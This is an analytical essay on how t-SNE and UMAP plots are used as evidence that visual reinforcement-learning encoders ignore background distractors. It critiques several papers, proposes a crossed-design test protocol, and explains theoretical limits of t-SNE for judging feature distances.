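Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, coloured their t-SNE plot by reward, which comes from the environment and so is not affected by the agent's errors in estimating value. DRIBO makes two randomly cropped versions of each frame and trains the encoder to keep what they share and discard the rest. The figure compares it with CURL, which also matches different crops of the same frame but has no term for discarding information.

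Lines again connect pairs of points to their images. According to the caption, the images in each pair this time have identical foregrounds and differ only in their backgrounds. Identical foregrounds would be rare in ordinary episodes, so these pairs may come from rendering the same pose twice. The points in each pair are close together in the DRIBO plot and far apart in the CURL plot. Fan and Li conclude that DRIBO "learns to disregard irrelevant information" and maps similar robot configurations to the same neighbourhood.

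An identical foreground allows a cleaner comparison than a merely similar one. But the caption gives no rule for choosing the pairs, and reward is a rather coarse label. A walker that moves at a steady speed earns about the same reward throughout its stride. A yellow region on the map could therefore contain every phase of the stride, and the colour would then be of little use for judging whether the encoder tracks the pose.

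The comparison with CURL also doesn't isolate the effect of DRIBO's loss, as Fan and Li point out, because DRIBO learns from sequences of frames and CURL learns from single steps. They therefore trained a version of DRIBO without the loss term that discards information. This version earned lower returns on unseen videos, and its features differed more between the two crops of a frame. I think the difference in features is more informative than the map, because it was computed from the full feature distributions.

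 It measures insensitivity to cropping, however, and two crops of one frame share most of the video behind the robot.

### Four episodes and the problem of time

Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, state their conclusion more forcefully. Their method, SAR, trains the encoder to predict features of the agent's sequence of actions. Because the robot moves in step with the actions and the background doesn't, this should make the encoder focus on the robot. They compare SAR with DrQ, which trains on randomly altered images.

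The SAR and DrQ maps use the same frames from four episodes. Between the maps, Liang and colleagues show three groups of what they call random observations. Observations within a group have similar task information but different video backgrounds, and they lie close together on the SAR map and far apart on the DrQ map. Liang and colleagues write that the visualisation "strongly confirms" the hypothesis that their method learns better representations than the baselines.

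Three groups can't support such a strong conclusion, for the reasons that apply to the DBC pairs. Using only four episodes adds another problem, because frames close in time are nearly identical. An encoder that stores only the walker's pose and one that stores only the background would both give consecutive frames similar features, since the pose and the video each change only slightly from one frame to the next. At a perplexity of 30, a frame's effective neighbours could be little more than the 15 frames before it and the 15 after it. Both maps would then consist of neat trails, with colours that change smoothly along them because reward usually changes gradually.

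Neighbouring points in the plot are informative when their frames come from different times. Ordinary episodes contain such frames, because a walker repeats the same stride while the background video changes. If frames from the same phase of many strides cluster together, the encoder has grouped them by pose. A researcher can check for this by sampling frames at random from many episodes, or by ignoring neighbours from the same few seconds.

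The caption of the SAR figure describes the colours as rewards, but the text treats them as state values and criticises DrQ because the values within a group are far apart. If the colours are rewards, this can't be a fault of the DrQ encoder, because each frame has the same reward on both maps. If they are the agents' own value estimates, the objection to the DBC colours applies here too, because SAR also uses the value error to train the encoder.

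### Colouring by background

The most direct way to use such a map is to colour its points by the distractor. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this for its method, CBM. CBM learns 128 reference points in feature space, called prototypes, and trains the encoder to assign each frame to prototypes with a similar reward and a similar predicted future. The baseline, Proto-RL, also uses prototypes but groups frames by their dynamics, without using the reward.

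The task is to swing up a pole attached to a cart. Liu and colleagues selected frames at random and coloured the maps first by predicted value, then by background video. Frames with similar predicted values fall in the same regions of CBM's map, but not of Proto-RL's. Frames with the same background video are spread evenly over CBM's map but gather in neighbouring regions of Proto-RL's. Liu and colleagues write that these results "prove that CBM filters out task-irrelevant information".

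The second colouring is a better test than the first because it could easily have come out badly for CBM. It shows that something other than the background mainly determines which frames are neighbours. Saying that CBM "filters out" the background is a stronger claim. Suppose different poses are typically 10 units apart in feature space, and the video shifts one otherwise constant feature by 0.1. The videos would mix thoroughly on the map, but the policy head could still identify the video behind every frame from that one feature.

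Colouring the plot by value gives less circular evidence for CBM than for DBC, because Liu and colleagues stop the reinforcement-learning loss from adjusting the encoder. But reward still influences the encoder through the prototypes, and CBM is designed to place states with similar values near each other. Liu and colleagues prove that if two states are within a bisimulation distance $\epsilon$ of the same prototype, their optimal values differ by less than $2\epsilon/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the weight of the future term in the metric.

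They also measured the clusters without using a map. They assigned each frame to its nearest prototype, took the true physical states $x_i$ from the simulator, and computed the Calinski–Harabasz index:

$$\text{CH} = \frac{\sum_{k} n_k \lVert C_k - C\rVert^2}{\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in k} \lVert x_i - C_k\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $K$ the number of clusters, $n_k$ the number of frames in cluster $k$, $C_k$ the average physical state in that cluster and $C$ the average over all frames. The index is high if physical states are similar within clusters and differ between them. CBM and Proto-RL started with about the same index, but CBM's rose during training while Proto-RL's stayed low. This is good evidence that CBM's clusters follow the physical state, although the features in those clusters can still contain traces of the video.

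### Noise that lasts as long as the recording

In these CBM experiments, each episode kept one background throughout. Gulati and Nemenman (June 2026) show in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* how much this can matter. They trained an encoder on real videos of a swinging pendulum, with no agent and no reward. In one version the encoder outputs only two numbers, so they could plot its features directly, with no risk of t-SNE artefacts.

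They added noise $\eta_t$ to every pixel, so that each frame became the clean frame plus $\sigma\eta_t$, and controlled how long the noise lasted:

$$\eta_t = \alpha\,\eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise changes completely at every frame. With $\alpha = 1$, one pattern stays in place for a whole trajectory, like dust on the lens, and the next trajectory has a different pattern. The strength $\sigma$ was 0.2 in both cases, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

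Without added noise, the features formed a ring, and the position around the ring followed the pendulum's angle. The ring remained under changing noise. Under fixed noise, it broke into clusters, one for each trajectory. Within a trajectory, the features still traced an arc as the pendulum moved, but the arcs didn't line up, so the same angle had different features in different trajectories. Someone who looked at one trajectory at a time would see an orderly arc and could easily miss the problem.

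The cause lies in the training loss. The encoder has to match a predicted feature vector $\hat z$ with the true next one, $z$, and tell it apart from a set of wrong answers $z^-$:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(\hat z, z)}}{e^{s(\hat z, z)} + \sum_{z^-} e^{s(\hat z, z^-)}},$$

where $s$ is a similarity score. In the standard version, the wrong answers come from other trajectories. A noise pattern that is unique to each trajectory identifies the right answer perfectly, so the encoder can bring the loss close to zero without representing the angle at all. Gulati and Nemenman instead took the wrong answers from other moments of the same trajectory. Then the pattern is the same in all the candidates and doesn't help. In a trajectory of 17 frames, an encoder that stored only the pattern would have to guess among 17 equal candidates, for a loss of $\ln 17 = 2.83$. With this change, the ring came back.

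The same failure occurred with a different architecture and a simulated moving dot, in experiments that also varied how long the noise lasted. With the standard loss, errors in recovering the dot's position grew as the noise became more persistent, until they approached those of random guessing. Longer recordings didn't help. The modified loss did well with both fast-changing and fixed noise, and did worst when the noise lasted about as long as the trajectory.

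Both systems are simple, and Gulati and Nemenman studied only this family of losses, so their results don't apply directly to DBC or SAR, which train their encoders with rewards or actions. But the results show that a distractor alone can create tight clusters. A plot therefore needs to be coloured by episode and background as well as by pose.

### The returns behind the plots

A plot can suggest why an agent copes with new backgrounds, but all four papers also measured whether it does, so it would be unfair to judge them by their plots alone. Zhang and colleagues trained DBC in front of moving coloured circles and tested it in front of natural videos. Fan and Li trained DRIBO with videos of people arranging flowers and tested it with videos of many other kinds. Its returns were on average 25% higher than those of the second-best method. Liang and colleagues trained SAR with two videos and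 tested it with 30 new ones, and it had the highest mean return on all six tasks. On the target-reaching task, it scored 795, against 672 for the runner-up.

These results are better evidence of robustness than any of the maps. They don't show that the encoder is responsible, since a method can also get a higher return by learning the task faster or estimating values more accurately. Liang and colleagues measure robustness more directly by computing the fraction of return each agent loses when it moves from familiar to new videos. SAR lost the least on most tasks, but losses across methods were generally 10% to 30%, so new backgrounds still had an effect.

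An agent's score may also drop only slightly on unseen videos because the agent never learned the task. Liu and colleagues combined CBM with two learning algorithms, DrQ and its successor DrQ-v2, and tested both versions on 30 unseen videos. On the walking task, the DrQ-v2 version scored 629 out of 1,000 and the DrQ version scored 30. They describe the decline from familiar to unseen videos as slight, so the DrQ version had probably never learned to walk.

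## What is gained when the background is swapped on purpose?

In an ordinary episode, each of the walker's states appears only with the background playing at the time. If the walker fell over only in front of the beach, a cluster of fallen walkers is also a cluster of beaches, and no colouring of the map can show whether the encoder grouped them by pose or by background. A researcher who controls the simulator can separate the two explanations by showing each chosen state in front of the same set of backgrounds and running every combination through the encoder, which statisticians call a crossed design.

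Write $z_{ij}$ for the features of state $s_i$ in front of background $\xi_j$:

$$z_{ij} = \phi\big(x(s_i, \xi_j)\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,m, \quad j = 1,\dots,k.$$

The features form a grid with a row for each state and a column for each background. Entries in the same row share a state, so any difference between them is caused by the background. Ideally, the entries within a row are equal and the rows differ from one another. The swap is an intervention in the causal sense, because the researcher sets the background $\xi$ instead of accepting whichever one occurred with the state $s$. Ordinary frames can show only that beach frames tend to have certain features, perhaps because of what the walker was doing at the beach.

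The grid also fixes the weakness of the linked pairs in the DBC and DRIBO plots, since nobody has to choose which pairs to show. Three papers from 2026 plot features after deliberate changes to the image, and what a reader can conclude from each differs a good deal.

### Ten states and forty photographs

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* compares the encoder of its method, T2RD, with those of three rivals. SVEA trains its value estimates on altered images but computes the training targets from clean ones. SGQN uses saliency maps to exclude irrelevant pixels. PIE-G starts from an encoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The comparison uses ten random observations from different states of the cart-and-pole task, with each background replaced by 40 unseen images to give 400 observations. On t-SNE maps coloured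 by state, T2RD has the tightest same-state groups and the clearest gaps between them.

The map's 7,800 pairs of frames that share a state but differ in background are much better evidence than three linked pairs. If the encoder had grouped frames by photograph instead of by state, each cluster would contain ten colours.

The map doesn't show that failure as clearly as it could, though. Each frame shares its state with 39 others but its photograph with only nine. At a perplexity of 30, a frame's group is large enough to fill its neighbourhood if the encoder sorts by state, but not if it sorts by photograph, so groups based on photographs would look more blurred. A rival encoder's map might therefore look messy even if the encoder sorts frames fairly neatly by background. The paper doesn't report the perplexity, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

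The comparison between methods has a similar problem. T2RD trains equally on two kinds of altered image. One blends in a photograph from Places, a dataset of ten million scenes, and the other passes the image through a random filter that changes colours and textures. SVEA's standard version uses only the blended photographs. T2RD's developers retrained SVEA and SGQN with both alterations for a table of returns, and those retrained encoders would have been the right ones to plot. If the maps show the standard versions, T2RD's neater groups may come partly from more varied training images.

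T2RD also trains directly for this test. One of its training losses is the average of $\lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the task-relevant vector for a clean observation and $\mu'$ is the one for its altered copy. Minimizing this loss pulls the two vectors together. The plot goes further than the training, because it replaces the background completely and uses images that are new to the encoder. But training included similar changes, and a still photograph doesn't test what happens when a video moves behind the pole.

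It is also unclear whether the maps show the task-relevant vector or the encoder's full output, because their description mentions only "the learned encoder". T2RD's image network outputs 14,112 numbers, which a later layer reduces to 200, half of them task-relevant.

### One state followed through training

T2RD's developers also combined a single observation with 80 unseen backgrounds and plotted both halves of the 200-number vector at several stages of training. As training progresses, the task-relevant points move closer together, while the task-irrelevant points spread out and separate from them. The developers present this figure as a way to "quantitatively analyze" the representations, but they report no measurements from it.

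The 80-background figure covers only one state, so it can't show whether the encoder ignores just the background or ignores everything. The second is a real risk when a loss rewards similar features. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, encoders trained only to predict their own next features began to give different states similar vectors. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors, revealed the problem, and an extra loss term that keeps the features diverse greatly reduced it. T2RD's ten-state map is some evidence that its encoder hasn't collapsed in this way.

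The separation between the two sets of points is also hard to interpret because two different output layers produce them. As with separately trained encoders, the sets could lie apart even if both contained the same information. A more useful figure would plot, for each training stage, the average distance between the 80 task-relevant vectors divided by the average distance between vectors for different states.

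### Original and altered frames

In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind DBC, train a drone to fly past obstacles to a target using one colour camera. They film real rooms with a phone and reconstruct them as three-dimensional scenes. A simulator then renders the drone's view from these scenes. The encoder learns by matching altered copies of the same image, then stays fixed while the policy trains.

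For their t-SNE plot, Zhang and colleagues changed the brightness of rendered frames by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, shifted the hue and put random colour patches on the background. Red dots represent original frames and green dots represent altered ones. The two colours lie close together on GaussFly's map but scatter on the map of a standard agent that learns its image features from reward alone. Zhang and colleagues cite the "tight clustering" as a sign that their encoder has learned invariant features.

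An invariant encoder gives each frame and its altered copy the same features, but the two colours don't show which green dot belongs to which red one. Suppose the alteration moved frames with an obstacle on the left to where frames with an obstacle on the right normally lie, and vice versa. The red and green clouds would overlap perfectly, but the drone would steer into obstacles. A thin line from each original to its copy would make this error visible.

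In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a simple platform game with one fixed appearance. They then held the state fixed and changed the background, added figures that resembled the agent, or altered the agent's appearance. They compared the full feature vectors directly rather than plotting them. The changes moved the features mainly along directions in which they already varied during training. These directions also distinguish one state from another, so with a new background, the policy head could receive features that resemble those of a different state.

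One measurement by Zelezetsky and colleagues shows why it helps to vary states as well as backgrounds. For new backgrounds, ten leading directions accounted for 87.5% of the squared shift in the mean and nearly all of the squared change in variance. However, the training set contained many states with one appearance, while the comparison set contained one state with many appearances. A perfectly invariant encoder would give the whole comparison set a single vector, so the variance would drop to zero in every direction, and would drop most where it had been largest. If each direction had half the variance of the one before, the first ten would account for over 99.99% of the squared change, even though the background had no effect. A crossed design avoids this problem because it compares each state with itself across backgrounds. The evidence for the direction of the shifts is better, because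 Zelezetsky and colleagues also compared the main directions of variation in the two sets and found them closely aligned.

GaussFly's training in the simulator already varies brightness and colour, so the plot mostly tests the kinds of change the system was built to handle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lighting in their reconstructed rooms is fixed, so they can only imitate lighting changes by editing the finished image. Moving a real lamp would also move the shadows, which brightening every pixel does not do.

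The encoder's training gives another reason why the map should identify states. The encoder learns to match images with altered copies, and one of the alterations is a horizontal flip. This encourages the encoder to ignore whether an obstacle is on the left or the right, which a drone needs to know. Enough information survived for the drone to reach its goal in 84% of simulated runs in a room where the policy hadn't trained. But if the encoder had lost the distinction between left and right, the red and green dots could have looked just as good.

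### Ten trajectories over ten videos

Freed and colleagues come closest to a full crossed design with moving backgrounds. Their agent, VIBES, controls a two-link arm to reach a target. They recorded ten trajectories of 100 states each and rendered every trajectory over ten videos. Whole trajectories are necessary because the encoder reads the history of observations and actions, so a single frame with a new background wouldn't be a normal input.

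They fitted one UMAP map to all 10,000 latent states and repeated it in a three-by-three grid. Each panel shows the full set in grey, with the states from one combination of trajectory and video in blue. The trajectory changes by row and the video by column. The blue points hardly move along a row but change position from one row to the next.

All nine panels use the same fit, so a reader can compare positions between them directly. A background-sensitive encoder would make the blue points move along a row, and a collapsed encoder would make the rows look alike. The ten-state T2RD map can also reveal both kinds of failure, but tracing a single photograph through it takes more work.

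Most of the distractors are probably new to the encoder. VIBES trained with only four background videos on this benchmark, so if the ten videos in the grid are all different, at least six were new. But Freed and colleagues don't mark which ones, and the grid shows only three. Showing a familiar video next to a new one would have been useful.

The blue path also doesn't show the order of its points. If a new video made the arm appear ten steps further along its trajectory, the path could look almost unchanged. Shading the points by time would reveal this. If the encoder received the same recorded actions with every video, those actions could also have helped keep the latent states aligned across videos, even where the images were misleading. In a live episode, a background that changed the arm's actions would also change the action history the encoder receives.

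| | T2RD | GaussFly | VIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10 states × 40 images | frames and altered copies | 10 trajectories × 10 videos |
| Colouring | by state | original or altered | one combination per panel |
| New to the encoder? | new images, familiar kind of change | partly | probably at least six videos |
| Other agents on the maps | SGQN, SVEA, PIE-G | standard PPO agent | none |
| Measurements in the full feature space | none | none | nearest neighbours, on other tasks |

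Each of these plots covers a single task. For VIBES, it is the benchmark task where the agent had its largest lead over earlier methods. None of the papers repeats its plot for several training runs, although Freed and colleagues use six runs for the neighbour measurements.

### What remains open

Results from a crossed design apply only to the states and distractors in the grid. Crossing ten states with forty backgrounds gives 400 images, but they aren't 400 independent tests because the same states and backgrounds are reused. If an encoder fails on one state in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten random states include no failure ($0.9^{10}$). If it fails on one background in twenty, there is a 13% chance that forty random backgrounds include no failure. Ten random states may also be easy to tell apart, in which case the test doesn't show whether the encoder can distinguish two pole angles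 that differ by a few degrees and need different actions.

An agent that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. The T2RD paper reports training SODA (Hansen and Wang, 2020) with one type of image alteration at a time. On a task in which a finger spins an object, training with random filters gave a return of 892 with new colours but only 363 with video backgrounds. Training with blended photographs gave 793 and 695, respectively. An agent could therefore look excellent on a grid of recoloured frames but cope badly with videos.

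How the researcher makes the swap also matters. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined a similar problem with saliency maps. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that the agent aims at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick wall inside the game, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel to its new position. They recommend changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new image, because editing pixels can produce images the game would never generate, and the network's output on those images may mean little.

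VIBES's test set follows this advice, because the simulator renders the trajectories over the videos. Pasting a photograph behind a pole can leave a sharp outline and the wrong shadows. An encoder might do badly on such images but handle real scenes well. It might also use the outline to find the pole, and the plot would then overstate how well the agent ignores the background.

Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something relevant as well. If the camera follows the walker and the swap replaces the floor, it removes the moving floor pattern that gave information about speed. The features should then change, and a loose cluster wouldn't be a fault of the encoder.

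Even if the background is swapped perfectly, the reader still sees the effect through a t-SNE plot, which distorts it. Bergam and colleagues prove that strongly and very weakly separated features can look identical in such a plot.

### A protocol for a fair plot

For the walker, the following steps would avoid most of these problems at little cost.

1. Pick 20 states at random from different episodes and 20 held-out videos, and render all 400 combinations in the simulator. Equal numbers give grouping by state and grouping by video the same chance to appear. Add a few pairs of similar poses that need different actions. If the encoder has a memory, replay whole trajectories.

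2. Plot the vector that the policy head receives, and fit each encoder's 400 vectors together on one map. When comparing encoders, use the same 400 images for all of them and don't compare cluster sizes between maps.

3. Show the map twice, coloured by state and then by video. A further map can isolate the background's effect by subtracting each state's average vector before the fit. If the remaining points group by video, the encoder still records the background. (*RoboFFT* describes the same choice for robot actions and leaves the averages in, so its map mixes variation within states with differences between them.)

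4. Repeat the fit with perplexities of 5, 10 and 15 and several random seeds. Each frame has 19 companions with the same state and 19 with the same video, so these settings don't force groups to merge. Include several training runs as well, since another seed for t-SNE doesn't show whether a newly trained encoder would behave the same way.

5. Make the same map for the encoder before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scan study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and warns that many methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The control is especially important for mild changes like GaussFly's. A slightly brighter frame is still very similar to the original, so even an untrained encoder might place the two side by side.

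6. Print distances from the full feature vectors beside the map. de Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on two-dimensional coordinates. Two averages are enough to start with: the distance between frames with the same state and different videos, and the distance between frames with different states and the same video. If these are 0.1 and 10, changing the video moves the features 1% as far as changing the state. Give the figure for the worst state too, because an average can hide one pose that the encoder handles badly. Some encoders add random noise, so it also helps to encode the same input twice. In VIBES, this noise alone puts two encodings of the same history about 0.1 apart, on vectors of length about 1.

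## What can tight clusters say about distances between features?

Suppose a researcher shows ten states in front of forty backgrounds, and the t-SNE map has ten tight groups, one per state, with all the backgrounds mixed inside each. These groups don't establish that the encoder gives all forty frames of a state nearly the same features, because that is a claim about distances in feature space and the map contains only positions in a plane. The map will usually show well-separated clusters if the features form them, but a researcher can infer much less about the features from clusters in the map.

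### From clustered features to a clustered map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, writing $\alpha$ for the factor that multiplies the affinities $p_{ij}$. They call $n$ points clustered if any two points in the same cluster of size $m$ have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$. This is about a tenth of what the pair would get if every point divided its weight equally within its own cluster. They prove that, with suitable settings, each cluster's diameter on the map shrinks exponentially until it is at most

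$$c\,h\,\Big(\alpha \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

where $h$ is the step size and $c$ a constant. The less affinity the points have to other clusters, the smaller the clump. Two clusters could still land in the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) prove in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE makes all clusters visible, with high probability, if two conditions hold. They count a cluster as visible if each of its points is at least twice as far from every outside point in the plot as from any point in the cluster. The first condition is that squared distances within each cluster are concentrated around some value $b$. The second is that squared distances between any two clusters are at least $(1+\gamma\ln n)$ times the larger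 of their $b$ values, where $\gamma$ measures how loosely the within-cluster distances are concentrated.

The conditions allow points in the same cluster to be far apart. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 points, the factor is 1.92, so points in different clusters need to be only about 1.4 times as far apart as points in the same cluster. For clusters of Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a typical point lies $\sqrt d$ from its own centre. In 10,000 dimensions these distances are 10 and 100, so t-SNE can separate clusters that are much wider than the distance between their centres.

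Both theorems have restrictions that matter for small plots. Arora and colleagues require $\alpha$ to be much larger than $k^2\sqrt n\ln n$ for $k$ clusters, but much smaller than $n$. With 10 states and 400 frames, the lower limit is about 12,000 and the upper limit is 400, so no value of $\alpha$ meets both conditions. Standard software uses $\alpha = 12$. The theorem also describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, but the algorithm then continues for hundreds of steps. In a test on handwritten digits, Linderman and Steinerberger found that the early phase did nearly all the clustering. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* reports experiments on points scattered over high-dimensional spheres in which the map changed considerably after the early phase, and the clusters had loosened by the end.

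The exaggeration factor therefore affects how tight clusters look. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) proposes switching exaggeration back on near the end of the optimization. With one million images of digits, a factor of 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters tighter and easier to tell apart. The images were the same with and without this setting, so the extra tightness came from the setting.

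These results still count in favour of t-SNE plots. If an encoder collapses each state's frames to nearly one point and keeps the states apart, we should expect a clustered map. Linderman and Steinerberger also infer that if clustered data produce $k$ groups on the map under strong exaggeration, the data contain exactly $k$ clusters. However, this inference assumes that the data are clustered, and it gives the number of clusters, not how far apart they are.

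### The same map from different distances

Bergam and colleagues prove that the map can't reveal how strongly the data are clustered. They measure the strength with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is 1 if every cluster is a single point and the clusters are apart, and 0 if a point is as far from its own cluster as from the next one.

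Their Theorem 3 starts with any dataset and any division into clusters. For every factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an impostor dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original. At every perplexity, the two datasets have exactly the same set of stationary maps, meaning the maps at which gradient descent can stop. Corollary 4 applies this to two clusters of equal size. A map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1, however close to 0. Bergam and colleagues prove the same for two other measures of clustering, including the Calinski–Harabasz index. (Liu and colleagues' use of that index for CBM escapes the problem, because they computed it from the robot's physical states and not from a map.)

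The proofs depend on a simple property of the neighbour weights. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between frames $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between different frames. The weights become

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
= \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}
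= p_{j|i}.$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ is the same for every neighbour of $i$, so it cancels at every bandwidth, and the perplexity search ends at the same $\sigma_i$ as before. The affinities therefore stay the same, and t-SNE uses nothing else from the data.

The five frames on a line at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 20 were between 1 and 20 apart. If we add 10,000 to every squared distance, they are between 100.005 and 101.98 apart. The frames are now nearly equidistant, but the weights in the earlier table stay exactly the same.

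Points with these new distances exist, although not on a line. We can construct them by giving each frame an extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that frame and 0 for all the others. Any two frames then differ in two of the extra coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

Two clusters that each consist of a single repeated point, one unit apart, have a silhouette score of 1. After the shift adds $C$ to the squared distance between every two points, points in the same cluster are $\sqrt C$ apart and points in different clusters are $\sqrt{1+C}$ apart, so the score is $1-\sqrt{C/(1+C)}$. This is 0.29 at $C = 1$ and 0.005 at $C = 100$, but t-SNE can still draw the same two dots.

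Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They scaled down the squared distances between cells so that the largest equalled a small number $\epsilon$, then added 1 to each. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, every distance would lie between 1 and 1.005. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor are hard to tell apart, but the full distance matrices show that the impostor's clusters are barely separated.

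The impostor dataset keeps the order of the original distances, so if cell A was closer to B than to C, it still is. A clustered map is therefore reasonable evidence that frames with the same state are closer to each other than to frames with other states. Showing invariance also requires measuring how large those distances are, because an encoder that ignores the background should make same-state distances close to zero, not just smaller than the others.

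### An encoder that keeps the noise

An impostor could occur in a real encoder, because the extra coordinates in the construction above have the same effect as random noise in a high-dimensional space. In such a space, the noise in each frame is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other frame.

Suppose a camera adds fresh noise to each frame and the encoder passes some of it on. The features are

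$$z = f(s) + u, \qquad u \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I_d),$$

where $f(s)$ depends only on the task-relevant state, $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in each feature (not a t-SNE bandwidth). For two frames with states $s$ and $s'$ and independent noise $u$ and $u'$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = \lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^2 + \lVert u-u'\rVert^2 + 2\,\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\cdot(u-u').$$

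Each coordinate of $u-u'$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the middle term averages $2d\sigma^2$. Its standard deviation is $2\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$, or $\sqrt{2/d}$ times the average. The last term averages zero. With many features, the noise therefore adds nearly the same amount, $2d\sigma^2$, to every squared distance. Arora and colleagues use the same fact in their proof for noisy clusters.

This illustrative example is calculated from these formulas and is not a published experiment. It has 10 states whose clean features are all 5 apart, with 40 frames per state, 1,000 features and a perplexity of 30. It compares an encoder that removes nearly all the noise ($\sigma = 0.001$) with one that keeps much more of it ($\sigma = 0.1$).

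| | Removes the noise | Keeps the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each squared distance | 0.002 | 20 |
| Distance between frames with the same state | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Distance between frames with different states | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Same-state distance as a share of different-state distance | 0.9% | 67% |
| Silhouette score of the features | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| t-SNE weight on frames with the same state | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

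The last row shows why the maps look nearly the same. Each frame shares its state with 39 others, enough for a perplexity of 30. For the noisy encoder, the bandwidth search gives $2\sigma_i^2$ of about 1.1. The squared distance to a frame with a different state is about 25 larger than to one with the same state, so its weight is about $e^{-25/1.1}$, or $10^{-10}$, times as large. The weight is even smaller for the clean encoder, but both are effectively zero.

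Within a group, the weights still vary because some noise vectors are closer together than others. If both encoders receive the same noise, this variation has the same pattern in each and differs only in scale. The bandwidth search removes that difference, so the two sets of affinities are almost identical, and so are the maps if they start from the same layout. Readers comparing the maps would judge both encoders equally good at ignoring the noise.

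A background that appears in several frames has a slightly different effect, because it shifts the features of all those frames in the same way. Suppose that, in a grid of 10 states and 40 photographs, each photograph adds its own random vector to the features, with the same strength of 0.1. Changing the photograph now moves the features by 4.5, and changing the state moves them by 5, so this encoder is very sensitive to the background. But the nine other frames with the same photograph get only about 0.2% of a frame's t-SNE weight, so the map would again show ten groups sorted by state. Real photographs would shift the features by unequal amounts, which widens the bandwidths and gives shared backgrounds more influence, so the map would hide the sensitivity less completely.

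### Is it a fault to hide noise?

Many users of t-SNE would call this behaviour a strength. Bergam and colleagues say that insensitivity to a constant shift may help filter out high-dimensional noise. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances between points became more equal, but the t-SNE map still showed two clear groups. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* includes a similar example with ten noisy groups in ten dimensions, where t-SNE clearly does better than PCA.

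Biologists have long argued about this. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared two-dimensional maps of cells with the original measurements of gene activity. They picked out small groups of cells in which every cell was equally far from the others. The distance was small in some groups and large in others, but on the map both kinds of group looked equally spread out. They also built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant. It preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

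In a published reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but argued that they measure the wrong thing, because biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. The types also had much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that noise obscures the original distances, and that preserving them may not be desirable. The labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have biased the comparison, but a simulation with known cell types led to the same conclusion.

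The reply is convincing for a biologist who wants to find cell types beneath measurement noise. But if camera noise is the distractor in an encoder test, the test should measure how much of it remains in the features, and a method that filters it out can't do that. The higher silhouette score that helps the biologist would make the encoder look more invariant than it is. Both sides of the dispute agree that these maps distort distances, and Lause and colleagues advise checking anything learned from a map against the high-dimensional data.

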